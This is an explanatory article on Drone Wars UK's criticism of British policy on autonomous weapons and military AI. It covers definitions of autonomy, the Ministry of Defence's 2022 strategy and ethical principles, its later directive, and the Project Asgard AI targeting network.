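# Drone Wars UK's criticism of British policy on autonomous weapons and military AI

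## What is Drone Wars UK, and what policy does it criticise?

Drone Wars UK is a small British campaigning group that researches and opposes armed drones and other new military technology. Chris Cole founded it in 2010. Since 2018 the group has also criticised the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person making that decision. The government says Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The current wording dates from June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published a strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in the armed forces and an accompanying policy paper on using AI responsibly. Drone Wars UK argues that the promise excludes very little, that the ministry has put speed ahead of restraint, and that only a binding treaty would keep people in control of the use of force.

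### The group and its standpoint

Cole is the only full-time employee, according to Drone Wars UK's *The Drone Wars Team*. Two colleagues each work three days a week. One of them, Peter Burt, handles the group's work on AI and autonomy, and wrote its 2018 report on autonomous drones and its 2023 evidence to Parliament. He previously ran the Nuclear Information Service, which researches British nuclear weapons.

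Drone Wars UK's objection to armed drones is older and broader than its objection to autonomy. The group's *Our Work* sets a long-term goal of an international ban on all armed drones, including those flown by remote control. The group believes that these aircraft make governments readier to use force, because their own soldiers run no risk, and that they encourage targeted killing and shift the burden of war onto civilians. Its *Our Mission, Role and Strategic Aims* states a more general opposition to "the harm done in the name of military security".

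Burt (2018), in *Off the Leash*, called the remotely controlled drone a "halfway house" towards a weapon that needs no operator, since engineers can add new functions to an existing aircraft one at a time. Drone Wars UK also objects to AI that proposes targets for people to approve. Its autumn 2026 article about an American missile strike on an Iranian primary school, *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, ends with a call to resist the rush to bring AI into warfare at all. A guarantee that a person would approve every shot would therefore meet the group's demand on autonomy but not its wider objection to military AI.

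Drone Wars UK is a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that formed in October 2012 and now has more than 300 member organisations, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. The coalition wants a new treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In Drone Wars UK's *Drone Wars and ‘Killer Robots’* the group picks out four of its own publications on the subject, from 2018 to 2022. With the later ones, the main texts are:

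- November 2018: *Off the Leash*, Burt's survey of British research that could lead to armed autonomous drones.
- February 2021: *Meaning-less Human Control*, a joint publication with the Centre for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, on what air defence systems reveal about the limits of human control.
- December 2021: *None Too Clever?*, a review of the military uses of AI.
- December 2022: Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances*, a short critique of the two documents that the ministry had published that June.
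- April 2023: Burt's *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, a submission to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems.
- July 2025: an article by Drone Wars UK on Project Asgard, the British Army's AI-assisted targeting network.
- September 2026: Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), an overview of current projects and spending.
- Autumn 2026: the article on the Minab school strike, which warns against British plans for AI targeting.

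Much of the group's original evidence comes from freedom of information requests, which oblige a public body to release documents unless an exemption applies. The group has made hundreds of them, according to Drone Wars UK's *Challenging increased secrecy around Britain’s military programmes*. In December 2023 the ministry told the *Financial Times* that it had invested in over 30 drone programmes and had "thousands of cutting edge aerial vehicles". Drone Wars UK asked for a list of the programmes. The ministry released it only after the Information Commissioner, who enforces the law on disclosure, threatened legal proceedings. Only seven of the 32 programmes listed had produced drones that were then in service.

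Other attempts failed. Drone Wars UK's *Index* of its publications lists defeats in 2013, 2017 and 2023 at the Information Tribunal, which hears appeals over refused requests. *The UK's forgotten war* describes the group's return to the tribunal in 2024 to contest the ministry's decision to stop releasing figures on drone operations, which it had supplied since 2010. The ministry has been even less forthcoming about AI. When Drone Wars UK compiled a list of 26 military AI programmes, officials refused to give any details of three Royal Air Force projects on it. The group's work on AI therefore relies more on policy papers and press reports. Its 2025 article on Asgard, for example, drew on journalists' accounts of a ministry briefing.

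### How a weapon works without an operator

Burt explained in 2018 that a machine acting autonomously has to sense its surroundings, make a decision, and act on it. A sensor such as a video camera collects data. Software then interprets the data, for instance by classifying a shape as a certain type of vehicle, and chooses what to do next. The machine carries out the choice by turning, following or firing. The software may have learned to classify objects from a large number of examples, a technique called machine learning. Good examples are scarce for many military tasks, which increases the risk of a wrong decision.

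The dispute over autonomy in armed drones centres on two critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it. Autonomous take-off, navigation and landing cause little dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses the two critical functions to define an autonomous weapon system as "a weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention". Burt adopted this definition in 2018 but by 2023 preferred the British campaign group Article 36's broader definition, which covers any technology that applies force based on computer processing of sensor data. The British government has declined to adopt an official definition.

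People can keep varying degrees of control over the critical functions. Under the tightest arrangement, a person approves each attack, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". The Reaper drones that Britain flew until 2025 worked this way, with a ground crew directly controlling the aircraft and its weapons.

Under a looser arrangement, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Automatic air defences can operate this way because an incoming missile may leave too little time for anyone to approve the shot. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use such systems. Britain uses the Phalanx, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft.

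In the loosest arrangement, a person sets limits beforehand, such as an area, a period of time or a type of target, and the weapon works within them on its own. Burt gave a hypothetical case in which a commander decides that only enemy fighters are present in a certain area and sends in a machine to find and kill everyone there. Whether the machine kills only enemy fighters depends on whether the commander was right and whether the situation changes after the launch.

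Burt told the Lords in 2023 that an operator could still approve each attack by the weapons in use in recent wars, but that a technical upgrade could remove the need for approval. The campaigners' own test is "meaningful human control". In Burt's version, this requires a human operator who oversees the weapon, understands how it works and is aware of the consequences of using it in the situation at hand, so merely having someone at the controls would not be enough.

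International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all these weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians proportionate to the military gain. Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a legal weapons review, in which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. None of these rules mentions autonomy, which states have discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their first meeting on the subject opened in Geneva on 13 May 2014. On the eve of the meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for an urgent ban.

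### The two documents of June 2022

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is a plan for bringing AI into use, with the stated vision of making British defence, for its size, the "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential" in the world. Its four objectives are to make the organisation "AI ready", to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British AI industry that serves defence and security, and to shape the technology's development abroad. The ministry wanted to move quickly because of rivals, and Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, wrote in the foreword that Britain must not cede adversaries a vital advantage. The ministry also expected new technology to leave so little time for decisions that forces would often have to respond "at machine speed".

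Most of the strategy concerns skills, data, research and purchasing, and many of the uses it describes are in offices, logistics and planning. It also includes a five-level scale of autonomy. At the first level, a human operates the system. At the second, the system assists the operator. At the third, it carries out pre-set tasks that the operator starts. At the fourth, it performs actions that the operator selects and supervises under specified conditions. At the fifth, it makes independent decisions within goals that humans have defined. The ministry did not specify the level at which a weapon becomes unacceptable, noting that the right level of oversight would vary with the system's design, its mission and the circumstances. It committed to keeping human political control at all times only for nuclear weapons.

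The companion paper, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), contains five ethical principles for AI and the policy on weapons. The ministry drew up the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months. The principles cover every use of AI in defence, "from battlespace to back office".

Human-centricity requires staff to assess a system's effects on people, including those it targets, throughout the system's life. Responsibility means that humans must remain accountable for what a system does, and that how they control it must be clear. Understanding means that people who work with a system know enough about it for their role, and that the ministry can audit either the system or its outputs. Bias and harm mitigation requires those in charge to look for unintended harm and reduce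 it. Reliability means that systems must be demonstrably robust and secure and perform within acceptable limits. These five principles are general standards of conduct and do not change existing legal duties. An advisory panel of outside experts and officials helped to shape them, but the ministry recorded that the panel had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

That policy is in the single-page Annex C. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that AI could lead to weapons that "identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement", and calls this "not acceptable". It then says that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". The ministry also opposes building or using any system that lacks "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout its life. It favours norms and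 codes of conduct, and names the CCW's expert group as its main forum for international discussion.

Elsewhere in the paper, the ministry explains that "context-appropriate human involvement" could mean "real-time human supervision" or control through "the setting of a system's operational parameters", meaning limits fixed in advance. The ministry argues that constant supervision can be an unnecessary handicap, for example when a ship is under attack from hypersonic missiles and its defences may have to open fire faster than any human could react. All three arrangements for human control can therefore meet the British requirement, depending on the circumstances. The first dispute between the group and the government is over how much the promise excludes.

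The statement's phrase "has no intention" describes the government's present plans. It creates no legal duty, and ministers could replace it by publishing a new policy. The UK Ministry of Defence called the statement its "position" in a written answer to Parliament, and the defence minister James Cartlidge repeated it almost word for word in the Commons in 2023, as Forces News reported. In 2018, Burt had asked for a binding political commitment that the UK would never use fully autonomous weapons, but the 2022 paper does not contain one.

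Annex C ties the policy to existing law at one point, where the ministry states that using a weapon without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement could not satisfy the basic principles of international humanitarian law. A government that wanted to drop the requirement for human involvement would have to withdraw that legal judgement as well as change its plans.

In 2026 some officials began to press for a change. The principles were still in force that April, when Pollard (2026) referred to them in *Armed Forces*, a minister's written answer about AI contractors and fully autonomous lethal operations. At the end of May the Financial Times reported, in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, that ministers were re-examining the rule that humans must always choose the targets. That rule is stricter than the one in the 2022 paper, since the ministry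 already accepts control by preset limits. But some officials wanted to make human involvement itself optional, according to the extract in the blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions themselves in exceptional circumstances.

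## Does the promise to have no fully autonomous weapons rule anything out?

The 2022 policy repeated, in the same words, a promise from the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual for officers who plan drone operations. But in 2022 the ministry also changed what it meant by "fully autonomous", so the promise has to be tested against each definition.

### The 2017 definition

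In the manual, the ministry distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It can choose a course of action to bring about a desired result without depending on human oversight, and its individual actions may be unpredictable. The ministry warned its officers that manufacturers often call a product autonomous when the British military would call it automated. It also wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and probably would not for many years, "if at all".

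Burt built the argument of *Off the Leash* on that admission. The definition in effect reserves the word "autonomous" for a machine with almost human abilities, which the ministry itself says nobody is likely to build for many years. A promise not to build one therefore rules out no project that engineers could now undertake. A simpler machine might match sensor data against stored profiles, pick out a target and fire. The ministry would class it as automated, so the promise would not apply. Burt added that the definition made autonomous weapons seem remote, which let ministers avoid the question of how to regulate the ones that were closer.

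The ministry's earlier doctrine supports this reasoning. In 2011, in a passage that Burt quotes, the ministry wrote that unmanned aircraft would inevitably locate and attack moving targets independently one day, though probably not much before 2030. Such an aircraft would be an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition whether or not it understood anyone's intent. Burt's account of the motive is less well supported. *Off the Leash* states that the ministry's definition was narrow partly to play down fears about autonomous weapons, but gives no source.

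The group Article 36 had made this argument earlier. In the week the manual appeared, its paper *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* objected that the definition would leave developers free to let computers choose targets repeatedly, since no designer would claim that the software "understands" its operator. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) concluded that the promise could look progressive without constraining anything.

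The manual also promised that British weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence said that a person who set the limits of an automatic mode in advance was exercising that control. On long missions in complicated surroundings, whoever was legally responsible would have to supervise to some degree throughout, so an armed aircraft would need a two-way data link, although perhaps not a continuous one. This practical limit on design came from the ministry's view of legal accountability, not from the promise about fully autonomous weapons. Burt replied that the manual described only "current" policy, which a later government could change.

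### The Lords' recommendation and the government's refusal

In its report of 16 April 2018, the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and said that this limited Britain's part in the international debate. It asked the government to convene military and AI experts and to adopt, within eight months, a definition the same as or similar to the one used elsewhere. In *Lords AI committee*, the group Article 36 welcomed the demand and complained that the existing definition belonged to science fiction.

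The government's reply reached the committee in late June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The government said the UK Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition" because the expert group meeting under the CCW had not yet agreed on one. The ministry gave the same reason when a peer later asked about the recommendation.

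No single international definition existed for Britain to copy, but the committee had asked only for one similar to those other states used. Disagreement among those states did not explain why Britain needed a threshold so much higher than theirs. Some officials had already begun to move away from the official definition. The group Article 36 drew attention to a ministry concept note of May 2018 on human-machine teams, which repeated the definition but suggested that it was more useful to treat autonomy as a relative capability to accomplish a task.

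After the refusal, a follow-up inquiry in the Lords warned that the definition would hamper the work of a planned defence AI centre. The government acknowledged that the various definitions were "challenging" and deferred to its forthcoming strategy, according to a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022).

### What changed in 2022

The June 2022 policy left out the language about higher-level intent. The Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, according to the manual's web page. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a later Lords inquiry, Tom Watts said the old phrase had "rightly" drawn criticism.

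The policy now tests for context-appropriate human involvement, so a weapon's sophistication no longer matters. Even a crude weapon could fail the test if nobody controlled it adequately, which means the policy now covers technology that engineers can already build. Burt's 2018 argument does not apply to this version, at least not in its original form. The difficulty now is deciding what counts as "appropriate" involvement.

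The British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign gave a mixed first reaction in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, from the group Article 36. They welcomed the end of the old definition and the government's acceptance that there is a line machines should not cross, and that ethics as well as law should help decide where it lies. But they complained that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean "almost anything", and that the military was in effect telling the public to leave the matter to it.

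The campaigners said the policy did not require people to control how long a weapon operates and over what area. In their view, it also should have required people to understand the weapon's target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data that causes it to fire, and to know what harmless things might fit that pattern. They added that the policy did not address whether a machine may identify human beings and fire at them automatically.

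The UK Ministry of Defence had said it left such details open because the right degree of autonomy varies with the system and its use. It wanted officials to decide case by case, with the same rigour as a legal weapons review. It did not accept that more autonomy necessarily makes a weapon more capable, and its default was to have people and machines work together. It also argued that a weapon can gain most of the benefit of speed and accuracy without being given "problematic levels of discretion or judgement".

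In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called the British policy a good start and thought other states might take up the idea of context-appropriate involvement, but said the work of deciding what it meant "has yet to be done". The government has not done that work in public. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* reports that in February 2024 the government refused to adopt any definition of an autonomous weapon. In the debate that April, Lord Browne, a member of the committee, complained that peers had to guess at the government's approach. They understood that it used NATO's definition of "autonomous", he said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), but that definition contains unexplained terms such as "goals" and "unpredictable".

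In a 2026 article about contracts for Project Asgard, the army's AI targeting network, Drone Wars UK called the test "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and said that nobody could know how it would work in practice. The second criticism is well founded, because the ministry has published no threshold. But "meaninglessness" goes a little too far, because a weapon that chose its own goals, with no one watching and no limits set beforehand, would fail the test on any reading. Few commanders would want such a weapon, though, and the policy gives outsiders no way to judge the less extreme designs that commanders might want.

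### A ship's gun under four definitions

The ministry's own example is ship defences that must fire at hypersonic missiles before a person could react, and it shows how much depends on the definition. The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun, which dates from the 1980s, already works in a similar way against slower missiles. The crew switches on an automatic mode and sets its limits. When the sensors detect an approaching object that meets the criteria, the gun fires without waiting for approval.

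The table compares this gun with Burt's hypothetical machine from 2018, which a commander sends into an area to kill everyone there.

| Definition | What decides the matter | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Machine sent to kill everyone in an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, 2017 | Whether it understands higher-level intent | Automated | Automated, if it follows fixed rules |
| Red Cross | Whether it selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Autonomous on a literal reading | Autonomous |
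| The group Article 36 | Whether it applies force after a computer processes sensor data | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Whether human involvement suits the context | Acceptable, if preset limits are enough | Unclear from the published policy |

The Phalanx gun is easy to classify under the 2017 definition. The Ministry of Defence described it as an automated system, designed to destroy incoming rockets in self-defence within very limited parameters. It added that lawful use can be easier to demonstrate when any response started by a human would have come too late.

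The Red Cross definition is harder to apply, because "human intervention" can mean approving the shot or just switching the gun on. If switching it on were enough, hardly any weapon would be autonomous, so Phalanx counts as autonomous if the definition is read literally. Burt nevertheless decided in 2018 that Phalanx was not "truly autonomous", reasoning that people intervene at certain points in its operation and that it does a single task in uncluttered surroundings. Elsewhere in the same report, Burt wrote that the gun selects targets autonomously and is meant to fire when humans have no time to respond. Drone Wars UK and the ministry therefore agreed that Phalanx was not autonomous, despite the literal reading of the group's chosen definition.

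The group Article 36's wider definition clearly covers automated air defences, since a computer processes sensor data and force follows. Burt adopted this definition in evidence in 2023, but proposed banning only weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot effectively control. Air defences would remain legal, but because their failures had already destroyed airliners and friendly aircraft, they would be subject to positive duties to keep them under meaningful control.

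Drone Wars UK's change of definition affects what it can claim. In 2018 Burt held that no truly autonomous weapon yet existed. On that view, the government was right to say that Britain had none, and the complaint was about the future. Under the group's 2023 definition, the navy has had autonomous weapons for decades. This does not make the government's statement false, because ministers speak only of "fully" autonomous weapons, but the group can no longer use "autonomous" to mean "unacceptable", and its statements from 2018 and 2023 need to be read separately. Its main criticism holds under either definition, because the 2017 promise did not cover weapons that select their own targets.

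The ship example shows that requiring a person to approve every shot would be a bad rule for missile defence, but not that the government must leave the limits unwritten. A ship's crew can say how long the automatic mode will run, how far it reaches and what kind of object will set it off, and the campaigners wanted these details in the policy. A rule that limited them could permit the ship's gun and still forbid a machine that searches an area for people to attack. The 2022 wording leaves officials to decide on both.

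### Does British research contradict the promise?

Drone Wars UK also argues that the government's research contradicts its claim to have "no intention" of developing autonomous weapons. Burt surveyed that research in 2018, using published material and freedom of information requests, and found that the Ministry of Defence, arms companies and universities were working on technology that "would enable" armed drones to carry out autonomous missions.

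For part of the survey, the group asked twelve universities between November 2017 and March 2018 which projects the ministry or three large contractors, BAE Systems, Thales and QinetiQ, had funded in relevant departments since January 2015. Seven reported at least one project that Burt thought relevant. Four reported none, and Oxford had not fully answered. Imperial College London withheld the titles of three projects worth about £1.1 million in total. The ministry's research laboratory had advised that even the titles could show enemies where British research was heading.

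These results show military money going into drone research, but they provide little evidence about weapons that choose targets. The largest project with a published title, worth £346,000, studied the airflow around a new warship. Others dealt with hydrogen power and gusts of wind. A Cambridge project on identifying vessels through turbulence came closer to targeting. Burt acknowledged that the survey was not authoritative and that some of the listed projects might have nothing to do with autonomy.

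Taranis, an experimental stealth drone built by BAE Systems, is stronger evidence. It had cost over £200 million since 2006, and the ministry paid half. In test flights it plotted its own route within set boundaries and searched for a target, which mission command would then verify. The company's programme manager told the *Daily Express* in 2016 that a human would very probably still have to decide on targets, but that the rules of engagement "could change". According to Burt, the project went ahead because the armed forces might one day need an autonomous strike capability. The ministry itself called Taranis "fully autonomous", which contradicted its own doctrine. However, Taranis was built to test technology and was not scheduled for production.

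Burt also quoted senior officers. A rear admiral had said that the navy would "embrace autonomy", which could refer to unarmed vessels. General Sir Richard Barrons, who had recently retired as head of Joint Forces Command, predicted that the temptation to acquire autonomous weapons would be "terrific", but his forecast did not commit the government to anything.

The ministry's AI strategy had referred to more than 200 research and development programmes involving AI. Drone Wars UK asked for the list, and in 2023 it obtained a second body of evidence. The ministry released 73 entries, withheld some names on security grounds, and admitted that it had never held a list of more than 200. An exercise in 2019 had identified about 140 activities. Officials had estimated the higher figure from their "understanding of the totality" of the work, so the public cannot reconcile it with the partial list.

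The 73 entries ranged from a future combat aircraft to a virtual assistant for administrative tasks. Several concerned drone swarms, or software that finds military targets in video, satellite images and radar data. In its headline, Drone Wars UK said Britain was developing technology "that allows autonomous drones to kill", but in the article it claimed only that the projects it singled out had "potential for use" in autonomous weapons.

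Work on components can support no more than that careful claim. Software that recognises a tank can draw an operator's attention to it or trigger a missile, and much of the underlying technology also has civilian uses, as Burt noted. Showing that the government intends to build the weapon would require evidence that it has decided to combine the components and remove the operator, such as a formal military requirement, a contract for the complete system or a change in the rules for its use. Neither the survey nor the list contains such evidence. Burt's remark that the government "wishes to keep its options open" fits the evidence better than the accusation that its promise is insincere.

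The two criticisms also depend on different definitions, because research can hardly break a promise that rules almost nothing out. Burt could consistently argue that the promise was empty under the ministry's definitions and doubtful under the Red Cross's. But a reader who takes both criticisms together may conclude that Britain is breaking a commitment that, by the group's own analysis, it never made.

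The question also applies to more recent programmes that are closer to producing a finished weapon. Drone Wars UK reported in autumn 2026 that the government had committed an initial £300 million to StormFighter, an armed, jet-powered drone that is to fly ahead of piloted aircraft and carry extra missiles. Whether StormFighter will be an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross sense depends on whether a pilot has to approve each attack or the software may select and attack targets by itself. Even in the second case, the ministry could call it acceptable under the 2022 test by setting limits before take-off. The ministerial review of human targeting decisions that the press reported in May 2026 is therefore more direct evidence of the government's intentions than any of the research projects.

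## Do the 2022 strategy and its ethical principles restrain the Ministry of Defence?

The 2022 policy lets officials decide how much human involvement each weapon needs, so its effect depends on their instructions and on who checks their decisions. Drone Wars UK argued from the start that the ethical principles would never slow the ministry down. The ministry has since issued more detailed rules and appointed officers to apply them. It has also begun to build AI into the process the armed forces use to choose targets.

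### The case against the strategy

In *Fine words, Few assurances*, Drone Wars UK called the ministry's handling of AI's dangers "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment". The group suspected that the ministry had published its principles mainly so it could cite them when someone challenged a particular use of AI. Burt repeated the charge to the Lords in April 2023, drawing on passages from the strategy.

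Burt began with the ministry's argument that Britain had to keep up with its rivals. Burt replied that any new technology in a rival's hands is a potential threat, so the same reasoning would justify any advanced weapon. The ministry had also written that it knew adversaries would use technology in ways Britain would consider unethical and unsafe. Burt answered that there was little information available about Russian or Chinese doctrine on military AI, and saw no reason to think Western systems would do less harm.

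Burt was right that a rival's progress cannot show which systems Britain needs or how safe they must be. But Burt also said the ministry did not appear to have seriously considered alternatives, such as working with other countries to control the technology. The strategy does commit the ministry to engaging with "potential adversaries" on the use of AI, a commitment that Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues singled out for praise in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. Discussing good practice with rivals falls well short of the arms control Burt had in mind, but the ministry had not ignored diplomacy.

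The most damaging passage Burt quotes is the ministry's stated aim to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI. The ministry also wanted to avoid "self-imposed limitations" that could prove arbitrary and soon go out of date. Burt concluded that it would develop capabilities first and worry about safeguards later. The ministry was explaining why it would not write fixed limits into the policy. It said that limits would come instead from reviewing each system throughout its life. The ministry therefore still accepted limits, but it would set them through internal decisions that outsiders may never see, rather than in a public document. Drone Wars UK also responded to the fear that fixed limits would hold back research, pointing out that governments already control encryption and nuclear, biological and chemical technology without stifling the science behind them.

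A separate dispute concerns how strict the reviews should be. The ministry applies a standard from British safety regulation, under which risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a hazard must keep reducing the risk until the cost, time and trouble of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. For example, they must fit a second sensor if it would make a machine much safer at a modest price, but may leave it out and accept the remaining risk if it would be very expensive and make almost no difference.

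Burt thought this too weak for AI in warfare and asked for a precautionary standard, which the ministry could relax once it had gained confidence in a system. The two standards differ most when the size of the risk is unknown, because comparing a risk with the cost of reducing it requires a reasonable estimate of the risk. Engineers can get one for a vehicle's brakes by testing them, but have much more trouble with software that learns from examples and may encounter situations they don't cover. Under a precautionary standard, the ministry would have to hold such software back until it had better evidence. Burt did not specify how much evidence would be enough, and a very strict standard could exclude software that made fewer mistakes than the people it assisted.

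Whittlestone and colleagues read the strategy more favourably. They worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and at two research centres that study the risks of AI and other technology. They had helped to shape the strategy by commenting on drafts, and were advising the ministry. They welcomed its commitments to consider "extreme and even existential risks", to identify safety, legal and ethical problems early, and to find better ways of testing AI.

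Their reservations were nevertheless close to Burt's. They warned that existing safety rules would often be insufficient for modern AI, and asked how the ministry could deploy it "at pace" while still working out how to test it. They said some uses might call for "strategic patience". They accepted that officials would have to make some decisions case by case, but wanted the ministry to set some red lines in advance.

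They also recommended a private-sector model of risk management, in which one group manages a risk, a second oversees the first and a third checks the work independently. Burt wanted the independent check to come from a new AI regulator outside the ministry, with power over the armed forces. Burt thought the ministry's internal regulators worked to lower standards than civilian ones and were less open. Whittlestone and colleagues were more willing to trust the ministry to deliver. Its record since 2022 offers some evidence on whether they were right.

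### The ethics panel and the missing guidance

The ministry's main source of outside scrutiny was its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members come from the ministry, the armed forces, industry, universities and civil society. The panel had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons and could advise on other subjects but had "no formal decision-making powers", according to *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the government unit that helped set up the panel.

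Drone Wars UK (2023) used a freedom of information request to obtain the panel's terms of reference and the records of its first five meetings. The ministry had asked the panel to advise on principles, a framework for putting them into practice, and procedures for making decisions that complied with them. The panel first met in March 2021, under the ministry's most senior civil servant, and discussed a draft of the principles. It discussed an updated draft later that month.

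The rest took much longer. In October 2021 the chair told members that the work must turn to implementation, and senior officials repeated the message in July 2022 and April 2023. At the April meeting the panel was still looking at a draft of the guidance. The panel was supposed to meet every quarter, or about nine times by then, but it had met only five times.

Drone Wars UK concluded that the ministry's commitment to ethics was "slowly waning", because the panel's meetings had slipped and less senior officials had taken over as chair. It also quoted a line from the minutes, "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". This was one member's remark, and the ministry had blacked out much of the surrounding discussion, so it is weak evidence of the panel's general view. Better evidence is that more than two years after the panel first met, staff working on AI projects still had no finished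 guidance on how to apply the principles.

According to the notes from July 2022, the armed forces needed constraints that met their legal and ethical obligations but "do not impede our ability to fight effectively". A panel member argued that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that ethical principles are pointless unless they can obstruct unethical conduct. Neither remark shows what the ministry would do if a useful system failed an ethical test, and the panel could not have stopped the ministry from going ahead with it.

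Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, who sat on the panel, told the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems that the panel was a first step in the right direction, but that so far its members had only received drafts and commented on them. Taddeo worried that practitioners left to themselves would turn broad principles into simple operational measures without weighing conflicting principles against each other, and wanted more openness and other boards with "a stick", meaning the power to veto or review operations.

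In December 2023 the committee found that the ministry's aspiration to be ambitious, safe and responsible "has not lived up to reality". This finding is useful support for the group's criticism because the committee did not share the group's wider opposition. In a passage quoted by POST, the committee called the effective integration of people and AI in weapons "essential", both to gain the benefits and to keep within international law.

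### What the 2024 directive added

The Ministry of Defence published the missing instructions in November 2024, more than two years after the principles, as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, summarises its rule as "appropriate human oversight".

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) says the directive requires each organisation within the ministry to submit a statement of AI ethical assurance, supported by evidence that others can audit. In response to the directive, each has also nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Seventeen organisations have one, from the army to the UK Hydrographic Office. The officers must make sure that their organisation has a process for dealing with each of the five principles, trains its staff, and reports serious risks to senior managers.

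These officers do not test or certify AI systems and are not responsible for their use on operations. Project managers deal with most risks themselves. The directive addressed the group's complaint that the ministry had no framework for applying its principles, and it gave each organisation a named person accountable for those principles. It did not create the outside regulator that Burt wanted, and the senior officers work for the organisations that are adopting the technology.

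In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence summarised the officers' first statements and said its implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". It acknowledged gaps in skills, data management and governance. A small majority of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, although a minority were not yet using AI. Some of the experts supporting the senior officers did this work alongside their main jobs. The ministry judged that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but it based this judgement on the organisations' own statements.

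In the same document, the ministry wrote that AI technologies "can no longer be treated as experimental". By the ministry's own account, the technology had matured before the arrangements for controlling it. This admission supports the group's case better than anything in the panel's minutes.

The ethics panel kept meeting, although the group had feared it would fade away. By October 2025 it had met ten times and reviewed draft policy and real cases. But only five of those meetings took place in the two and a half years after April 2023, half the quarterly rate that the ministry had planned.

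The ministry also gave a fuller account of "context-appropriate human involvement". It linked the need for human intervention to the legal obligations of people in roles from development through assurance to use. Some of the human involvement in an attack could therefore take place in a laboratory or an office, long before anyone finds the target. This matters for the army's new targeting network, in which software does much of the work staff officers used to do.

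### How Project Asgard turns a detection into a strike

Project Asgard is a communications and decision-making network that the army hopes will help it find and hit targets much faster. The army took a prototype to Estonia for a NATO exercise in May 2025. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025) describes the network, relying largely on reports of a ministry briefing that July.

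The process starts when a drone, a radar or a soldier detects something. Lattice, a command and control program from the American company Anduril, connects devices in a mesh network, so they can relay messages through one another. Altra, from the German company Helsing, identifies the target and "fingerprints" it. The target then goes to a system called PRIISM for legal review, an estimate of the harm to civilians and civilian property, and a choice of weapon. The exercise included two drones that destroy themselves when they strike, Helsing's HX-2 and the jet-powered DART 250, which has a range of 250 km.

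Officials at the briefing said the network had a human in the loop. In POST's hypothetical example of the wider system that Asgard belongs to, a ship detects drones heading for a British base and automatically sends the data to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot the drones down. The i Paper reported, however, that Asgard could technically run without human oversight. People involved in the project did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. Human approval is therefore a policy requirement, which the army could remove without designing a new weapon.

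General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said that a process that used to take hours or days now took "seconds or minutes". Drone Wars UK argued that at this speed people rubber-stamp the machine's output. A person who approves a target has to judge whether it is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. If software supplies the identification and the estimate of harm, and the person has only seconds to respond, they have little chance to check either for mistakes.

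Walker's figure covers the whole chain, though, so we can't tell from it how long the person has to decide. A network could save hours by moving data faster and still leave a commander ten minutes to think. In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, a minister promised to cut the time "from decision to strike", which would not shorten the time spent deciding. The ministry also wants faster decisions. In January 2026 it named 26 companies that will develop software for Asgard, under an arrangement focused on the "Decide" part of the process. The tender, as quoted by Drone Wars UK, was for both "decision-support and decision-making software".

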